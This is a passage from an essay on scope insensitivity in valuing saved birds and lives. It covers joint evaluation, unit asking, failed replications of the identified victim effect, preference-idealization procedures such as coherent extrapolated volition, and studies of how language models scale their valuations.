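The best version of this answer draws on Nozick's idea that one act can stand for a whole group of similar acts, as when a dieter treats refusing one dessert as refusing them all. The shopper's $80 could likewise stand for how she treats wildlife in general. She would then have no reason to pay it again each time a charity divided its work differently, and she could reasonably give the same amount each year. But she would still have to choose which programme gets the money, and if she cares about birds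 at all, she should prefer the one that saves 200,000 to the one that saves 2,000.

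## What people do when they see the numbers and think again

In *Measuring Nonuse Damages Using Contingent Valuation*, Desvousges, Johnson and colleagues (1992) asked each shopper about only one quantity of birds, so no shopper contradicted herself. Researchers have also tried showing people several quantities and telling them about the bias. If the flat pattern is a mistake, either one should make people want to answer differently.

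### Several quantities side by side

Psychologists call it separate evaluation when people judge one option alone, and joint evaluation when they judge several together. The two can produce opposite answers. In 1996 Christopher Hsee, who later worked on the panda experiment, asked people what they would pay for a used music dictionary. One dictionary had 10,000 entries and looked like new, and the other had 20,000 entries and a torn cover. People who saw only one of them offered more for the smaller dictionary ($24 against $20), while those who saw both offered more for the larger one ($27 against $19).

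Hsee's explanation is that few people know whether 10,000 entries is a lot, while anyone can tell that a torn cover is bad. A second dictionary gives people something to compare the number with. The figure of 2,000 birds may likewise mean little to a shopper who doesn't know how many birds usually die in oil ponds.

Surveys can supply the comparison through a choice experiment, in which respondents repeatedly pick between programmes that differ in size, cost and other features. The researcher works out from these choices what they would pay for each feature. In a 2003 paper, Vivien Foster and Susana Mourato compared this format with ordinary contingent valuation in a British survey about the work of charities, and found that the choice experiment was more sensitive to scope. Such results need careful reading because analysts often assume in their statistical model that every unit is worth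 the same, and a constant price per unit then reflects that assumption rather than the respondents' answers.

An American experiment on safety regulation avoids this problem because 600 people each gave their own figures for three quantities in turn. Some read that a rule would prolong 10, 100 or 1,000 lives and said what cost to the nation would be acceptable. Others read that a rule would cost $100 million, $1 billion or $10 billion and said how many lives it would have to prolong. In some subgroups the answers changed in proportion to the quantity or by more, but in general a tenfold change in the quantity changed the answers less than tenfold. Whether the quantities were shown in rising or falling order made no difference.

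The second group's answers make it unlikely that the first group valued each further life less. If ten times as many lives were worth only five times as much, then on the same curve a rule that costs ten times as much would have to prolong about 27 times as many lives. People asked for less than ten times as many. The implied value of a life therefore fell with the size of the rule in one version and rose in the other, and no single view about the value of lives produces both. People seem instead to adjust their answers too little, whatever unit they answer in. This is evidence against treating a weak response to quantity as a preference, even when people have seen all the quantities.

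Seeing the options together can also reduce giving. *Sympathy and callousness* (Small, Loewenstein and Slovic, 2006) describes an experiment by Tehila Kogut and Ilana Ritov in which some people could give to one identified victim, some to a group of identified victims, and some to either or both. The single victim received more than the group when people saw only one of the options. When they saw both, the two received similar amounts, but fewer people gave and the average gift was smaller. Joint evaluation removed the preference for the single victim but did not make people sensitive to number, since they gave about as much to one person as to several.

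### Pricing one child first

Unit asking is a simpler way to bring number into the decision. People first say how much they would give to one member of a group, then decide how much to give to the whole group. Hsee, Zhang and colleagues (2013), in *Unit Asking*, described donors as "initially scope insensitive and subsequently scope consistent". In their first experiment, 180 people considered Christmas presents for 20 children from poor families. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Bringing In More Donations to the Cause*, those asked only about the whole group offered about $18 on average, while those first asked about one child offered the group about $49. With real money, the method raised donations to a group of schoolchildren by about 90 per cent among 320 employees of a Chinese company, and donations to doctoral students by more than 500 per cent among 101 wealthy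 business students.

The effect has replicated reasonably well. Simmons (2013), in *A New Way To Increase Charitable Donations*, repeated the Christmas experiment twice online and found the effect both times. It was smaller than in the original, and it was not statistically significant in the first attempt, with about 100 people per group. Karlsson, Hellström and colleagues (2020), in *Unit Asking: A method for increasing donations*, found it for children, animals and the environment.

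Even the original result is far from proportional. A separate group in that experiment, which considered only one child, offered about $15, so a proportional offer for 20 would be about $300. If the people who offered $49 for 20 children also offered $15 for one, their elasticity was about 0.4. That is high for this literature, but these people had just answered a question about a single child. Simmons also found that his participants offered significantly more for 20 children than for one even when different people answered the two questions, so they were less insensitive to begin with than the theory supposes.

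A more serious problem is that a larger gift to 20 children doesn't show that the number 20 had any influence. The main comparison is between people who answered the extra question and people who didn't, and the group is the same size for both. To test whether unit asking makes people sensitive to number, researchers have to vary the group's size. *Investigating (sequential) unit asking* (Maier, Caviola and colleagues, 2023) did this in four donation studies with 2,045 people. The studies also tested a longer version, in which the number of people to be helped rises step by step to the whole group. Both versions raised donations, and the longer one raised them more in three of the four studies, but there was no evidence under either version that larger groups attracted larger donations.

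A fifth study, with 537 people, used a contingent valuation design instead of a decision about donating. People did respond to scope, however the researchers asked the question. This is only one study, but it suggests that many people distinguish what a rescue is worth from what they should give.

Other experiments suggest why the first question raises gifts. Americans playing the role of aid officials rated their motivation to help 20 sick children on a scale from 0 to 100. Considering a different project for one child first did not raise their motivation, and in one experiment it lowered it (76 against 82). When the one child was among the 20, motivation rose from 82 to 87. Thinking about one child first therefore helps only when people see that what they said about that child applies to the others too, which suggests that they are trying to be consistent.

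### Teaching people about the inconsistency

Small and colleagues tried to correct people more directly. They paid 121 people on a Pennsylvania campus $5 each for an unrelated survey, then gave them a chance to donate some of it to the charity Save the Children. Some read about Rokia, a seven-year-old girl in Mali, and saw her picture. Others read statistics about hunger affecting millions of people in four African countries. Half of each group first read a short lesson, which explained that people react more strongly to specific individuals than to statistics and gave the example of "Baby Jessica", a child in a well for whom the public had donated over $700,000. The average gifts were:

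| | Rokia | Statistical victims |
|---|---|---|
| No lesson | $2.83 | $1.17 |
| Lesson | $1.36 | $1.26 |

The lesson made people almost perfectly consistent, but by halving the gifts to Rokia, while gifts to the statistical victims hardly changed. In the terms of the dispute over multiplying and dividing, the participants divided. Small and colleagues remark that insight here "seems to breed callousness".

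The researchers considered whether people had taken the lesson as a criticism of giving too much to individuals. In a second study, with 99 people, half read that people react more strongly to individuals and half that they react less strongly to statistics. The wording made no significant difference, and all four averages lay between $1.00 and $1.43. This is some evidence against that explanation, though people who have just read about an inconsistency may suspect disapproval whatever the wording. In a third study, with 159 people, participants gave Rokia an average of $2.38 when they read about her alone and $1.43 when they also read the statistics. In a fourth, 165 people first either did arithmetic or described their feelings. Those who had done arithmetic gave significantly less to Rokia, but gifts to the statistical victims again did not differ.

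Reflection does not necessarily lead people to conclude that they should care less. In the first study, the lesson did not significantly change how upset, sympathetic or responsible people said they felt, so those who read it seem to have relied less on a feeling they still had. Reading about millions of hungry people may also have made a gift of a dollar or two look useless. And thinking sometimes makes people more generous. Small and colleagues cite a study in which people decided which AIDS patients deserved subsidized drugs. Distracted liberals gave less support to patients they blamed for their illness, but those who were not distracted supported all the patients equally.

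Small and colleagues accept that a utilitarian should value lives equally, but they deny that there is a correct amount to give. They therefore can't say whether people give too much to Rokia or too little to everyone else. Their appeals for Rokia and for the statistical victims also differ in number, vividness and country all at once. The experiment tests whether people want to treat one victim and many victims consistently, not whether they think that 200,000 should attract more money than 2,000.

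The result is now in doubt. Maier, Wong and Feldman published a replication in 2024, and FORRT, an online atlas of replications, records it as failed in its entry on *Sympathy and callousness*. An identified victim attracted no more donations than statistical ones, with an estimated effect of zero and a narrow margin of error. If people don't favour Rokia to begin with, a lesson can't remove that preference. The replication used hypothetical donations where the original used cash, so it doesn't quite refute the original, but larger samples elsewhere point the same way. In *Revisiting the impact of singularity on the Identified Victim Effect*, Majumder, Tai and colleagues (2024) repeated another experiment, by Kogut and Ritov, with 2,003 Americans. FORRT's entry on *The "identified victim" effect* reports that they found no difference in willingness to contribute between a single identified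 victim and a single unidentified one.

The psychologist Gilad Feldman, a co-author of both replications, summarizes the wider evidence in a signed peer review. A 2016 meta-analysis of 41 effects found only a weak advantage for identified victims, a correlation of 0.05, which fell to 0.002 after adjustment for journals' tendency to publish positive results. The failed replications remove most of the support for the claim that teaching people about the inconsistency makes them give less. They are not evidence that people are sensitive to number. If people give the same amount to help one child as to help several million people, that is a very clear case of scope insensitivity.

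### Turning feelings down

In *Escaping Affect* (2011), Daryl Cameron and Keith Payne argue instead that people expect the needs of a large group of victims to be overwhelming and protect themselves by dampening their emotions. They showed people either one child or eight children from Darfur. People felt less compassion for the eight than for the one only if they expected to be asked for money. In a second experiment, the drop in compassion appeared only among people who were good at controlling their emotions. In a third, they told some people to keep their feelings down and others to let themselves feel, and only the first group showed the drop.

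If this is right, people sometimes take in a large number and still respond weakly, since the number can put them off only if they notice it. Their weak response doesn't express a commitment either. A person who feels less for eight children because someone is about to ask her for money is protecting her money or her peace of mind, and few people would defend that as what they stand for. More time to think could then make people less responsive, by giving them more time to turn away.

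Cameron and Payne measured compassion rather than what people would pay, and they compared one victim with eight, so their results don't transfer easily to someone who offers $80 to save birds. The recent failures to find any advantage for a single victim also make it unclear how often compassion drops as the number of victims grows. Still, in their first experiment, the prospect of paying changed how people felt about the same children, so a researcher who wants considered answers has to separate what people think a rescue is worth from their wish to avoid paying.

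### What a changed answer proves

Defenders of the linear repair can argue that joint evaluation gives people information they lacked, so their answers come closer to what they really value. This argument has some merit. When researchers restate the costs of government programmes in thousands of dollars or less instead of millions and billions, people rank the programmes by cost more accurately. That ranking has a right answer, and people miss it because the original numbers mean little to them. If 2,000 birds mean equally little to a shopper, a comparison should help her understand what she is buying.

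The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argues against trusting joint evaluation as a general rule. In *On Preferring A to B, While Also Preferring B to A* (2018), he accepts that people judging one option alone may neglect what they cannot evaluate, but argues that people who see options side by side may give too much weight to whatever differs, including differences that will hardly affect their experience. Someone comparing two televisions in a shop may pay a lot extra for a slightly sharper picture, then never notice it at home without the other screen beside it. Sellers can exploit either kind of evaluation by choosing which options to display together.

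How far this applies to the birds depends on what the shopper is paying for. If she is paying to save birds, the comparison draws her attention to something real, because the other 198,000 birds live or die whether or not she compares the programmes. If she is paying for moral satisfaction, the television is a good analogy. She will help one programme and feel much the same about it whatever its size, so she has no reason to pay for a contrast that existed only on the questionnaire. Joint evaluation therefore can't settle the dispute by itself, because we have to know which reading is right before deciding how much authority to give the joint answer.

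People may also change their answers just to look consistent. Dan Ariely, George Loewenstein and Drazen Prelec showed in 2003 that answers can be orderly even when the values behind them are arbitrary. They asked people how much money they would want for listening to an unpleasant noise, after mentioning an arbitrary anchor. People sensibly asked for more money for longer noises, but how much they asked for overall depended on the anchor, so their sensitivity to length did not show that they knew what they wanted.

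Unit asking could work in the same way. One test would be to reverse the questions, so that people first decide on a gift for all 20 children and then say how much they would give to one. If people mainly want to be consistent, donors who begin with $18 for the group should offer about 90 cents for one child, while those who begin with $15 for one child should go up towards $300 for the group. Both sets of donors would be responding to the number of children, but their gifts per child would differ by a factor of about 17. If thinking about one child arouses sympathy that then extends to the rest, reversing the order should have a different effect, because the sympathy would come too late to influence the gift to the group.

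People who sincerely revise their answers may still not make them proportional to the number of birds. A shopper who sees all three programmes and offers $80, $120 and $200 has noticed the numbers, but her elasticity is still only 0.2. She might value each further bird less, or pay a fixed sum for the gesture and a little more for the birds, or be as bad at scaling her answers as the people in the regulation experiment. Her new answers suggest that the number of birds matters to her, but they don't support multiplying by a hundred.

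### The missing experiment

People can change an answer without thinking the old one was wrong. They may be following a hint or making their figures consistent, and Small and colleagues' participants may have given less to Rokia without thinking that less was better. None of these experiments asked people whether they thought their flat answers were mistakes and then let them revise in either direction.

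Researchers have let people reconsider other supposed errors. In 1974, Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky gave people arguments for and against one of Savage's axioms of rational choice, and most of those who had broken the axiom stood by their choices. In *When Choices Are Mistakes* (2022), Kirby Nielsen and John Rehbeck asked participants to select the rules they wanted their decisions to follow, then choose between lotteries. When a choice broke a selected rule, participants could change the choice, give up the rule or leave the conflict as it was. Many changed the choice. These differing results are a good reason not to guess what people would say about the birds.

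A version for the bird survey could begin as the original did, with each participant valuing one quantity. The researcher would then show participants all three programmes, the three nearly equal averages and, in random order, the best short arguments for proportional value and for a fixed gesture. Participants would say whether they saw a mistake and, if so, whose it was. They could then raise, lower or keep their offer, and state offers for the other two quantities. Some offers should be binding, because people may endorse a principle more readily when they don't have to pay for it. Participants should also say which programme they would fund if only one could go ahead.

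If people who began with 2,000 birds and people who began with 200,000 ended up at roughly the same price per bird, that would be the best evidence so far that they have a linear value that the first question failed to elicit. If each group simply scaled its first answer to the number of birds, the final prices per bird would differ by a factor of about 90, and the revision would show little more than a wish to be consistent. Some people might keep the same offer for every programme, say that they meant it, and still want the largest programme to go ahead, as the more defensible versions of the symbolic reading predict.

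Inviting people to revise their answers can itself lead them to think something is wrong with those answers. A further group should therefore see all three quantities from the start, and those who give proportional answers should get the same two arguments and the same chance to change their minds. If they move away from proportionality as often as the others move towards it, the invitation itself probably causes most of the changes.

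## Which reading each idealization procedure selects

One can also try to predict what people would conclude after more thought. Philosophers and AI researchers have proposed idealization procedures, which are rules for getting from a person's actual values to the values they would hold if they were better informed, more consistent or more reflective. A designer might use one to set an AI system's goals, so it matters a good deal whether the result treats 200,000 birds as a hundred times as important as 2,000 or about equally important.

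Suppose that one shopper, asked on separate occasions, offers $80 for each of the three quantities. If only one programme could go ahead, she would pick the one that saves 200,000 birds. She agrees that each bird's death is as bad as any other's, and she describes her payment as her way of standing up for wildlife. An analyst who wants to know what she really values could use any of four procedures:

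| Procedure | Input | Operation | Output for the shopper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correcting facts | Her answers and her beliefs | Replace false beliefs with true ones and predict her new answers | Nearly flat |
| Consistency with the least change | Her answers and a list of consistency rules | Find the nearest values that obey the rules | Nearly flat, unless proportionality is one of the rules |
| Endorsement | Her dispositions and her opinion of each | Remove those she rejects and work out her answers again | Flat or proportional, depending on how the analyst describes the dispositions |
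| Full reflective extrapolation | A model of her mind and everyone else's | Predict what she would want after much more learning and reflection | A clear preference for saving more birds, but no clear price |

### Correcting her facts

*Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) gives an example of the kind of mistake this procedure handles well. Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. Someone who knows this and wants to help Fred won't simply hand him box A, because in an important sense Fred wants box B.

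The shopper hasn't made that kind of mistake about the number of birds, because the questionnaire states it, but she may be wrong about other things. Respondents in the Lofoten survey thought the largest oil spill much less likely than the smallest, and adjusting for this widened the gap between their offers by a factor of about 1.4. If the shopper has similar doubts about the largest programme, correcting them would raise her offer for 200,000 birds to about $110. She may also not know how many birds die in oil ponds each year, but learning the total gives her no reason to pay a hundred times as much for the largest programme unless she already cares about the total.

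This result depends on what the analyst means by knowing a fact. The shopper can repeat the figure of 200,000 and still have pictured only one bird. If knowing the figure means picturing every death vividly, the analyst must show her the deaths, which would take more than 55 hours at one second each. She would probably go numb long before the end. The analyst would then have to decide whether her numbness is a considered response to what she has seen or a failure to take it in. Her answer might also depend on whether she is shown one bird at length before or after she is given the figure.

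The analyst must also decide whether it is a fact that a hundred times as many deaths are a hundred times as bad. If it is, correcting the person's factual beliefs leads to the linear repair, at least as a view about how bad the deaths are. But people who reject the repair deny that this is a fact she has overlooked.

### Consistency with the least change

Standard economic theory permits the shopper to offer $80 for every quantity. Her answers conflict only because she would choose the largest programme over the others but pay no more for it. The analyst can remove the conflict by adding a tiny amount for each bird. At a thousandth of a cent per bird, her offers become $80.02, $80.20 and $82, which agree with her choice. An even smaller amount would also work.

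A rule of least change therefore favours the symbolic reading almost automatically, because it keeps whatever she said, including anything she said without thinking. To get the linear repair, the analyst has to add proportionality as a rule and choose how to measure change. Counting the changed answers gives a three-way tie, since the analyst can keep any one of the $80 offers and alter the other two. Minimizing the total change in dollars keeps the offer for 200,000 birds, at 0.04 cents a bird. Measuring each change as a ratio instead keeps the offer for 20,000, at 0.4 cents a bird.

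Correcting the answers one at a time doesn't help either, because the price per bird then depends on which quantity the analyst asks about first, and the possible prices differ by a factor of a hundred.

### Asking what she endorses

Several dispositions could affect the shopper's offer. She may choose a sum that matches her feeling about one bird, she likes to acknowledge a good cause with a respectable gift, and she thinks every bird's death is equally bad. The analyst could ask her which of these she wants to shape her values, and then discard the rest.

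Her answers will depend on how the tendency behind her offer is described. Most people would reject a tendency to overlook 198,000 birds, but many would keep a tendency to support wildlife without doing the arithmetic. The same $80 could fit either description. The analyst can't tell which is accurate without knowing what produced the offer, and psychologists still disagree about that. Even if the shopper did overlook the birds, she might reject the way she reached $80 and still decide it was the right amount to give.

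The order of the questions could also matter. If the analyst first asks the respondent whether each bird's life counts equally and then whether the number of birds should affect her payment, she will probably say yes to both. If the analyst first asks whether a decent person can simply do her part without calculating, the respondent may say yes and then deny that her payment should depend on the number. This is a guess about the bird case, but Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, cite a 1983 study as evidence that people's judgements of their own values change with something as trivial as question order. The analyst could sensibly ask in both orders and keep only the answers the respondent gives both times, but this might leave no verdict on proportionality.

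### Full reflective extrapolation

Coherent extrapolated volition is Yudkowsky's proposal for what a superintelligent AI should aim at. The AI would predict what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, had grown up farther together and "were more the people we wished we were", and act where those wishes agree. He intended it as a starting point that could rewrite or replace itself.

With more knowledge and faster thinking, the shopper would come across the arguments for counting birds and for valuing the gesture. People who know those arguments well still disagree, so a great deal depends on what kind of person she wishes she were. Yudkowsky explains this part with another story about Fred, who has decided to kill Steve. Fred says he is doing it because Steve hurts people, but his real motive is hatred, which he sincerely believes never justifies killing. Yudkowsky would predict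 that Fred would be horrified if he hated Steve less, and would therefore leave the murder out of Fred's volition.

One could instead weaken Fred's moral belief and leave his hatred alone, and then he would have no regrets. Yudkowsky's choice is right because Fred hopes to become someone who hates nobody, and that hope would grow stronger over the years. The shopper resembles Fred if she wishes she cared more about each bird. The analyst should then weaken her indifference to the number, which moves her towards proportional value. If she admires people who do their part without calculating, the analyst should weaken her urge to multiply instead. If she has neither wish, this part of the procedure selects neither reading. The Yudkowsky reader who compared scope insensitivity with boredom bets that careful reflection would make people more empathetic, but not fully proportional in their concern.

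Yudkowsky expected some predictions to be unclear and named three ways this can happen. There is "spread" when a person could end up wanting several different things, "muddle" when her wishes contradict each other, and "distance" when the predicted wish would be hard to explain to her as she is now. The shopper would readily agree that the largest programme should go ahead if all three cost the same, so that wish has little spread, muddle or distance. A wish to pay $8,000 for it would have far more distance and probably more spread. When a prediction was unclear, Yudkowsky wanted the AI to listen to warnings but be slow to act on positive wishes. It would try not to let birds drown needlessly, but it wouldn't commit the shopper's savings to saving them. Later in the same paper he decided that these rules might not belong in the starting design.

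The design also has the AI determine whether Fred wants a desire to count towards his volition before it works out what that volition is. If the shopper has to decide, before hearing any arguments, whether her taste for gestures should count, she will probably include it, and all her later reflection will start from there. Yudkowsky recognizes that different starting definitions may lead to different end points, each stable by its own standards, and he can accept this as long as the result is a good world to live in. But the shopper might approve of herself after reflection whether she had come to value birds in proportion to their number or had kept to a fixed gesture, so the analyst couldn't use her approval to decide which of the two to aim for.

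### Why behaviour doesn't settle it

Each of these procedures needs a prior judgement about what counts as an error. It would be convenient if the analyst could get that judgement from the shopper's behaviour, but Armstrong and Mindermann prove that this is impossible. They divide a person into a reward function R, which assigns a value to each outcome according to what she wants, and a planner p, which turns her wants into behaviour and contains all her biases. If π is everything she would do in every situation, then an account of her fits whenever

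p(R) = π

For any behaviour and any reward function, some planner makes the equation true. The proof takes one line, since p can be a planner that produces π whatever R is. All of these accounts fit the shopper's three offers:

| What she wants | How she gets from wants to answers |
|---|---|
| As many birds saved as possible, each counting equally | She pictures one bird and names a sum to match |
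| To make one gesture for wildlife | She reasons perfectly |
| As many birds dead as possible | She pictures one bird and then does the opposite of what she wants |
| Nothing | She says $80 whenever someone asks |

Scientists often deal with this kind of problem by preferring the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an account's complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that would produce it, and find that preferring the simplest account doesn't help. Any account that fits has to contain enough information to reproduce the person's behaviour, and adding that she wants nothing makes the program only slightly longer. A realistic account needs a much longer program, because it has to specify the strength of each of her biases. Turning a realistic account into its exact opposite also adds almost nothing, so simplicity can't even establish that she wants the birds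 to live. Between the first two rows, simplicity would if anything favour the gesture, because every bias takes extra words to describe.

More surveys alone would not solve the problem, because the proof already assumes that the analyst knows what the person would do in every possible situation, including how she would react to seeing the three offers side by side. If she then said that she had made a mistake, she might be a linear valuer who had noticed a slip, or someone who values the gesture and wants to please the researcher. Her remark becomes good evidence once the analyst assumes that people are usually sincere and right about their own mistakes. Most people would accept this mild assumption, but the analyst can't derive it from what she says.

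People work out what others want all the time, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann answer this objection by saying that people must share assumptions about what others are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. Those assumptions rule out the bottom two rows, since nobody believes that the shopper wants dead birds. But they don't decide between the top two, because people who share them still disagree about whether she has overlooked the birds or made a gesture. That disagreement is a more serious obstacle than the endless number of absurd accounts.

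Examining the person's internal decision procedure might help. In an appendix, Armstrong and Mindermann describe a poker hand in which Alice stays in against Bob. She wants to win his money if she estimates her chances from the cards and stays in when they are good, but she wants to flatter him by letting him win if she estimates her chances from how confident he looks and stays in when they are bad. Neuroscientists might similarly discover whether the figure of 200,000 influenced the shopper's $80. That would test valuation by prototype directly, but even if she never used the figure, we still wouldn't know whether she should have.

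An analyst who can't choose between the readings might average them. Suppose that the analyst gives a 99 per cent chance to the view that she values a gesture at $80 and a 1 per cent chance to the view that she values each bird at 4 cents. The expected value to her of saving N birds is then

0.99 × $80 + 0.01 × $0.04 × N

This comes to $80 for 2,000 birds, $159 for 200,000 and about $4,080 for 10 million. The linear reading, which the analyst considered very unlikely, accounts for half the value at 200,000 birds and nearly all of it at 10 million. Averaging in dollars therefore favours the linear reading when the number of birds is large. Armstrong and Mindermann warn more generally that an AI may concentrate on an improbable account of what someone wants if the gain under that account would be large enough.

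### A rational shopper inside the shopper

Many economists who study biased decisions treat choices that break the rules of rationality as mistakes, and try to reconstruct what the person would have chosen without those mistakes. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) argue in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* that this method assumes a perfectly rational agent trapped inside a psychological shell, and that nobody has explained how such an agent would think.

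In one example, students who had just received a coffee mug wanted a median of $7.12 to give it up, while students who could choose between a mug and money valued the mug at $3.12. Owning a mug for a few minutes is a poor reason to value it more than twice as highly, but we can't tell from that whether $7.12 is too high or $3.12 is too low.

In their central case, a man called Joe takes cake or fruit in a cafeteria, whichever is displayed more prominently on the counter. They imagine a SuperReasoner who has Joe's feelings but unlimited attention, information, intelligence and self-control. If the reasons for cake and the reasons for fruit don't determine which is better, SuperReasoner makes no error by taking whichever is more prominent, just as Joe does. So even perfect reasoning may not produce a fixed preference for the analyst to discover.

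If the shopper had these powers, she would take in all 200,000 birds. She might still find nothing that determines how many dollars a bird is worth to her, and $80 might remain as good an answer as any other. But for anyone who cares about birds, each additional bird is a reason to prefer the larger programme, whereas a cake's position is no reason to eat it. Infante and colleagues accept that a household makes a mistake when it pays more than it needs to for exactly the same energy. Saving 2,000 birds when the same money would save 200,000 of the same kind looks like a similar mistake. Their critique therefore weakens the idea of a true price per bird much more than the idea that she really prefers to save more of them.

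Infante and colleagues doubt that the inner agent can be identified with slow, deliberate thinking, though Hsee and Rottenstreich's finding that people's offers depend more on quantity when they calculate gives the idea some support. Slow thinking evolved later than quick thinking and seems to assist when quick thinking runs into difficulty, so there is no obvious reason to expect it to supply a full set of preferences on its own. The shopper can calculate what 200,000 birds are worth once she has a price for one, but she can't get that price by calculating.

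Whether choices look inconsistent also depends on how someone describes the options. Savage broke his own axioms for rational choice when he first considered a pair of choices between gambles. He then restated the gambles as draws from 100 numbered tickets, saw that in each choice 89 of the tickets gave the same prize whichever gamble he took, and concluded that those tickets were irrelevant. The shopper could restate the largest programme as a hundred programmes that save 2,000 birds each, and would then see no reason to value some less than others. She could also restate all three programmes as ways of covering oil ponds, and they would look much the same. Both descriptions are true, but they lead to opposite readings of her offers.

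In *On the Econ within*, the philosopher Daniel Hausman (2016) separates three criticisms of preference purification: that purified preferences have no basis in psychology, that there is little evidence about them, and that policy should make it easier for people to choose instead of satisfying purified preferences. He questions all three. In their reply, *‘On the Econ within’*, Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) acknowledge that Hausman does not fully endorse the approach they criticize. An economist can also deny needing an inner agent, because one can say that the shopper would choose differently if she paid more attention without believing that there is a second shopper inside her. This seems right, but the economist still has to say which conditions are better for choosing, and that is what people disagree about in the case of the birds.

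### Preferences about preferences

Armstrong's own response is to look for assumptions that people already make about each other. In *Ultra-simplified research agenda*, he argues that an AI needs a human theory of mind to infer what people want from what they do. People have this ability by instinct but can't easily spell it out, so designers would have to give it to the AI deliberately. They could start from how people imagine the value of hypothetical actions and events. The AI would also have to account for meta-preferences, which are preferences about one's own preferences, such as a wish to be more generous. *Full toy model for preference learning* applies the method to a simple imaginary agent, combining its contradictory and incomplete preferences with its meta-preferences in a single utility function.

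Meta-preferences are useful here because they include the shopper's own view of what counts as an error. If she wishes she responded more to numbers, the analyst has a reason to give less weight to her wish to make a gesture. But the analyst still needs a rule for combining the two wishes, and a seemingly minor detail of that rule can determine the result. Suppose the analyst scores each wish from 0 to 1 and weights them equally. Any programme satisfies the wish to make a gesture, so every programme scores 1 on that wish. If saving 200,000 birds scores 1 on her wish to respond to numbers, saving 2,000 scores 0.01. The averages are 1 and 0.505, so the largest programme is worth about twice as much as the smallest. If the analyst instead reserves the top score for saving all 10 million birds, the averages are 0.51 and 0.5001, and the largest programme is worth only 2 per cent more.

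Armstrong wants to construct a utility function that is good enough to avoid terrible outcomes even if someone makes these choices differently. He doesn't claim to discover one that was there all along. This more modest aim seems achievable in the bird case. Any rule that gives some weight to each bird will rank the largest programme first when the costs are equal, though how much an AI should spend on it will depend on the rule.

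### Separate budgets for gestures and outcomes

Perhaps the analyst doesn't have to choose. In *Purchase Fuzzies and Utilons Separately* (2009), Yudkowsky distinguishes "fuzzies", the good feelings people get from helping, from "utilons", units of good actually done. He advises people to seek each separately, in whatever way is most efficient. Holding a door open for someone can supply the good feeling, while money meant to do good should go wherever it does the most good, even if giving it feels like nothing special.

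The shopper could apply this by setting aside $80 a year for gestures and another $200 for results. The first sum would express what she stands for, and she could spend it without counting birds. She would spend the second on whatever saves the most birds per dollar. The charity that relabels one rescue as a hundred small programmes could then get no more than $80 from her gesture budget. On this reading, her original answers were not a mistake. She was telling the researcher her budget for gestures, and had not been asked about her budget for results.

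The sizes of the budgets remain arbitrary. To justify spending $80 and $200 rather than $270 and $10, someone must compare the value of a gesture with the value of a bird. The second budget also needs a common unit. Counting birds is enough to rank saving 200,000 above saving 2,000, but not to choose between saving birds and saving people. *Fuzzies* might also become harder to buy once she knows that her other budget does most of the good.

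*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) raises a more general doubt about procedures that end in a single function. It argues that preferences fail to capture the full meaning of human values and that utility functions neglect the possibility that some values share no common scale. If standing up for wildlife and saving birds are such values, there is no correct exchange rate between them. Separate budgets would suit them better than a single price, at least until the shopper has to move a dollar from one budget to the other.

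The weight the split gives each reading depends on the total amount of money. A fixed $80 is 29 per cent of the $280 she gives now, but only 0.008 per cent of $1 million. An AI that managed vast resources on her behalf and kept her gesture at $80 would behave almost exactly as if it had adopted the linear repair. If it reserved 29 per cent for gestures at every scale, most of a huge fortune could still go to saving lives, but the symbolic part would no longer be a small indulgence.

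### Letting a language model do the idealizing

A designer might ask a language model what the shopper really values. *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026) gives some reason to worry about how the designer asks. Marks and Vollberg had models rate how it would feel to win or lose sums between £0.20 and £12, on a scale from −50 to 50. They then fitted the ratings with a power function, whose exponent works like an elasticity.

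When nine models rated each sum in a separate prompt, the exponents ranged from 0.01 to 0.37. The largest sum was 60 times the smallest, so its rating was only 4 per cent higher with an exponent of 0.01 and about 4.5 times as high with an exponent of 0.37. Two of the models also rated all the sums together in one prompt, and their exponents rose to between 0.87 and 0.98. When those two rated one sum at a time with their earlier ratings in view, their exponents fell in between, at about 0.34 to 0.56. The pattern was the same for questions about rises and falls in the price of a stock.

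Some of the change may come from the format, since a model that sees the whole list can spread its ratings across the scale. But the format probably doesn't explain all of it, because the intermediate results came from models that still answered one item at a time. Choices between a gamble and a sure sum were also much closer to proportional than the isolated ratings. Five of the nine models took the gamble at least 94 per cent of the time when its expected value was higher.

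If models treated birds as they treat these sums, asking about each programme in a separate prompt would produce something like the symbolic reading, and listing all three in the same prompt would produce something like the linear repair. But the study covers only small amounts of money and stock prices. The models also rated outcomes in the first person, so the results don't show how well they would predict a person's considered values. Marks and Vollberg conclude that which of these patterns is preferable is a normative question with no neutral answer.

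*Utility Engineering* (2025), by Mazeika and colleagues, comes closer to the birds because its outcomes include numbers of human lives. The researchers had models choose between many pairs of outcomes, inferred a value for each outcome from the choices, and fitted a logarithmic curve to the quantities of each good:

value = a + b × ln(N)

On this curve, going from 2,000 lives saved to 20,000 adds as much value as going from 20,000 to 200,000. An AI that acted on it would be indifferent between saving 20,000 people for certain and an even chance of saving either 2,000 or 200,000, although the gamble saves 101,000 on average. Its choices would be much less sensitive to number than the linear repair requires, though it would still prefer to save more people, other things being equal.

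Even if the curve fit choices about lives well, a designer could not conclude from that whether to keep it. The models learned from human writing, and they could have picked up the same curve from people who had thought carefully about numbers or from people who had ignored them.

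## Who gains under each reading

Economists had practical reasons to argue about answers like the shopper's $80. On 24 March 1989 the tanker Exxon Valdez ran aground in Prince William Sound, Alaska, and spilled about 11 million gallons of crude oil, killing as many as 250,000 birds by one estimate. How much Exxon owed depended partly on whether such answers could count as evidence of a loss.

### The Exxon Valdez case

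Federal rules from 1986 had favoured polluters. They limited a claim to the cost of restoring a place or the value lost to its users, such as anglers and boaters, whichever was less. Officials could claim nonuse value, what a place is worth to people apart from any use of it, only if they could not measure any use value. In 1989 a federal appeals court overturned both restrictions in *Ohio v. Interior*, ending what *Natural Resource Damages* (2011) calls the "second-class status" of nonuse values. Few Americans would ever visit Prince William Sound, so a very large claim there had to rest mainly on nonuse values, which only surveys could measure.

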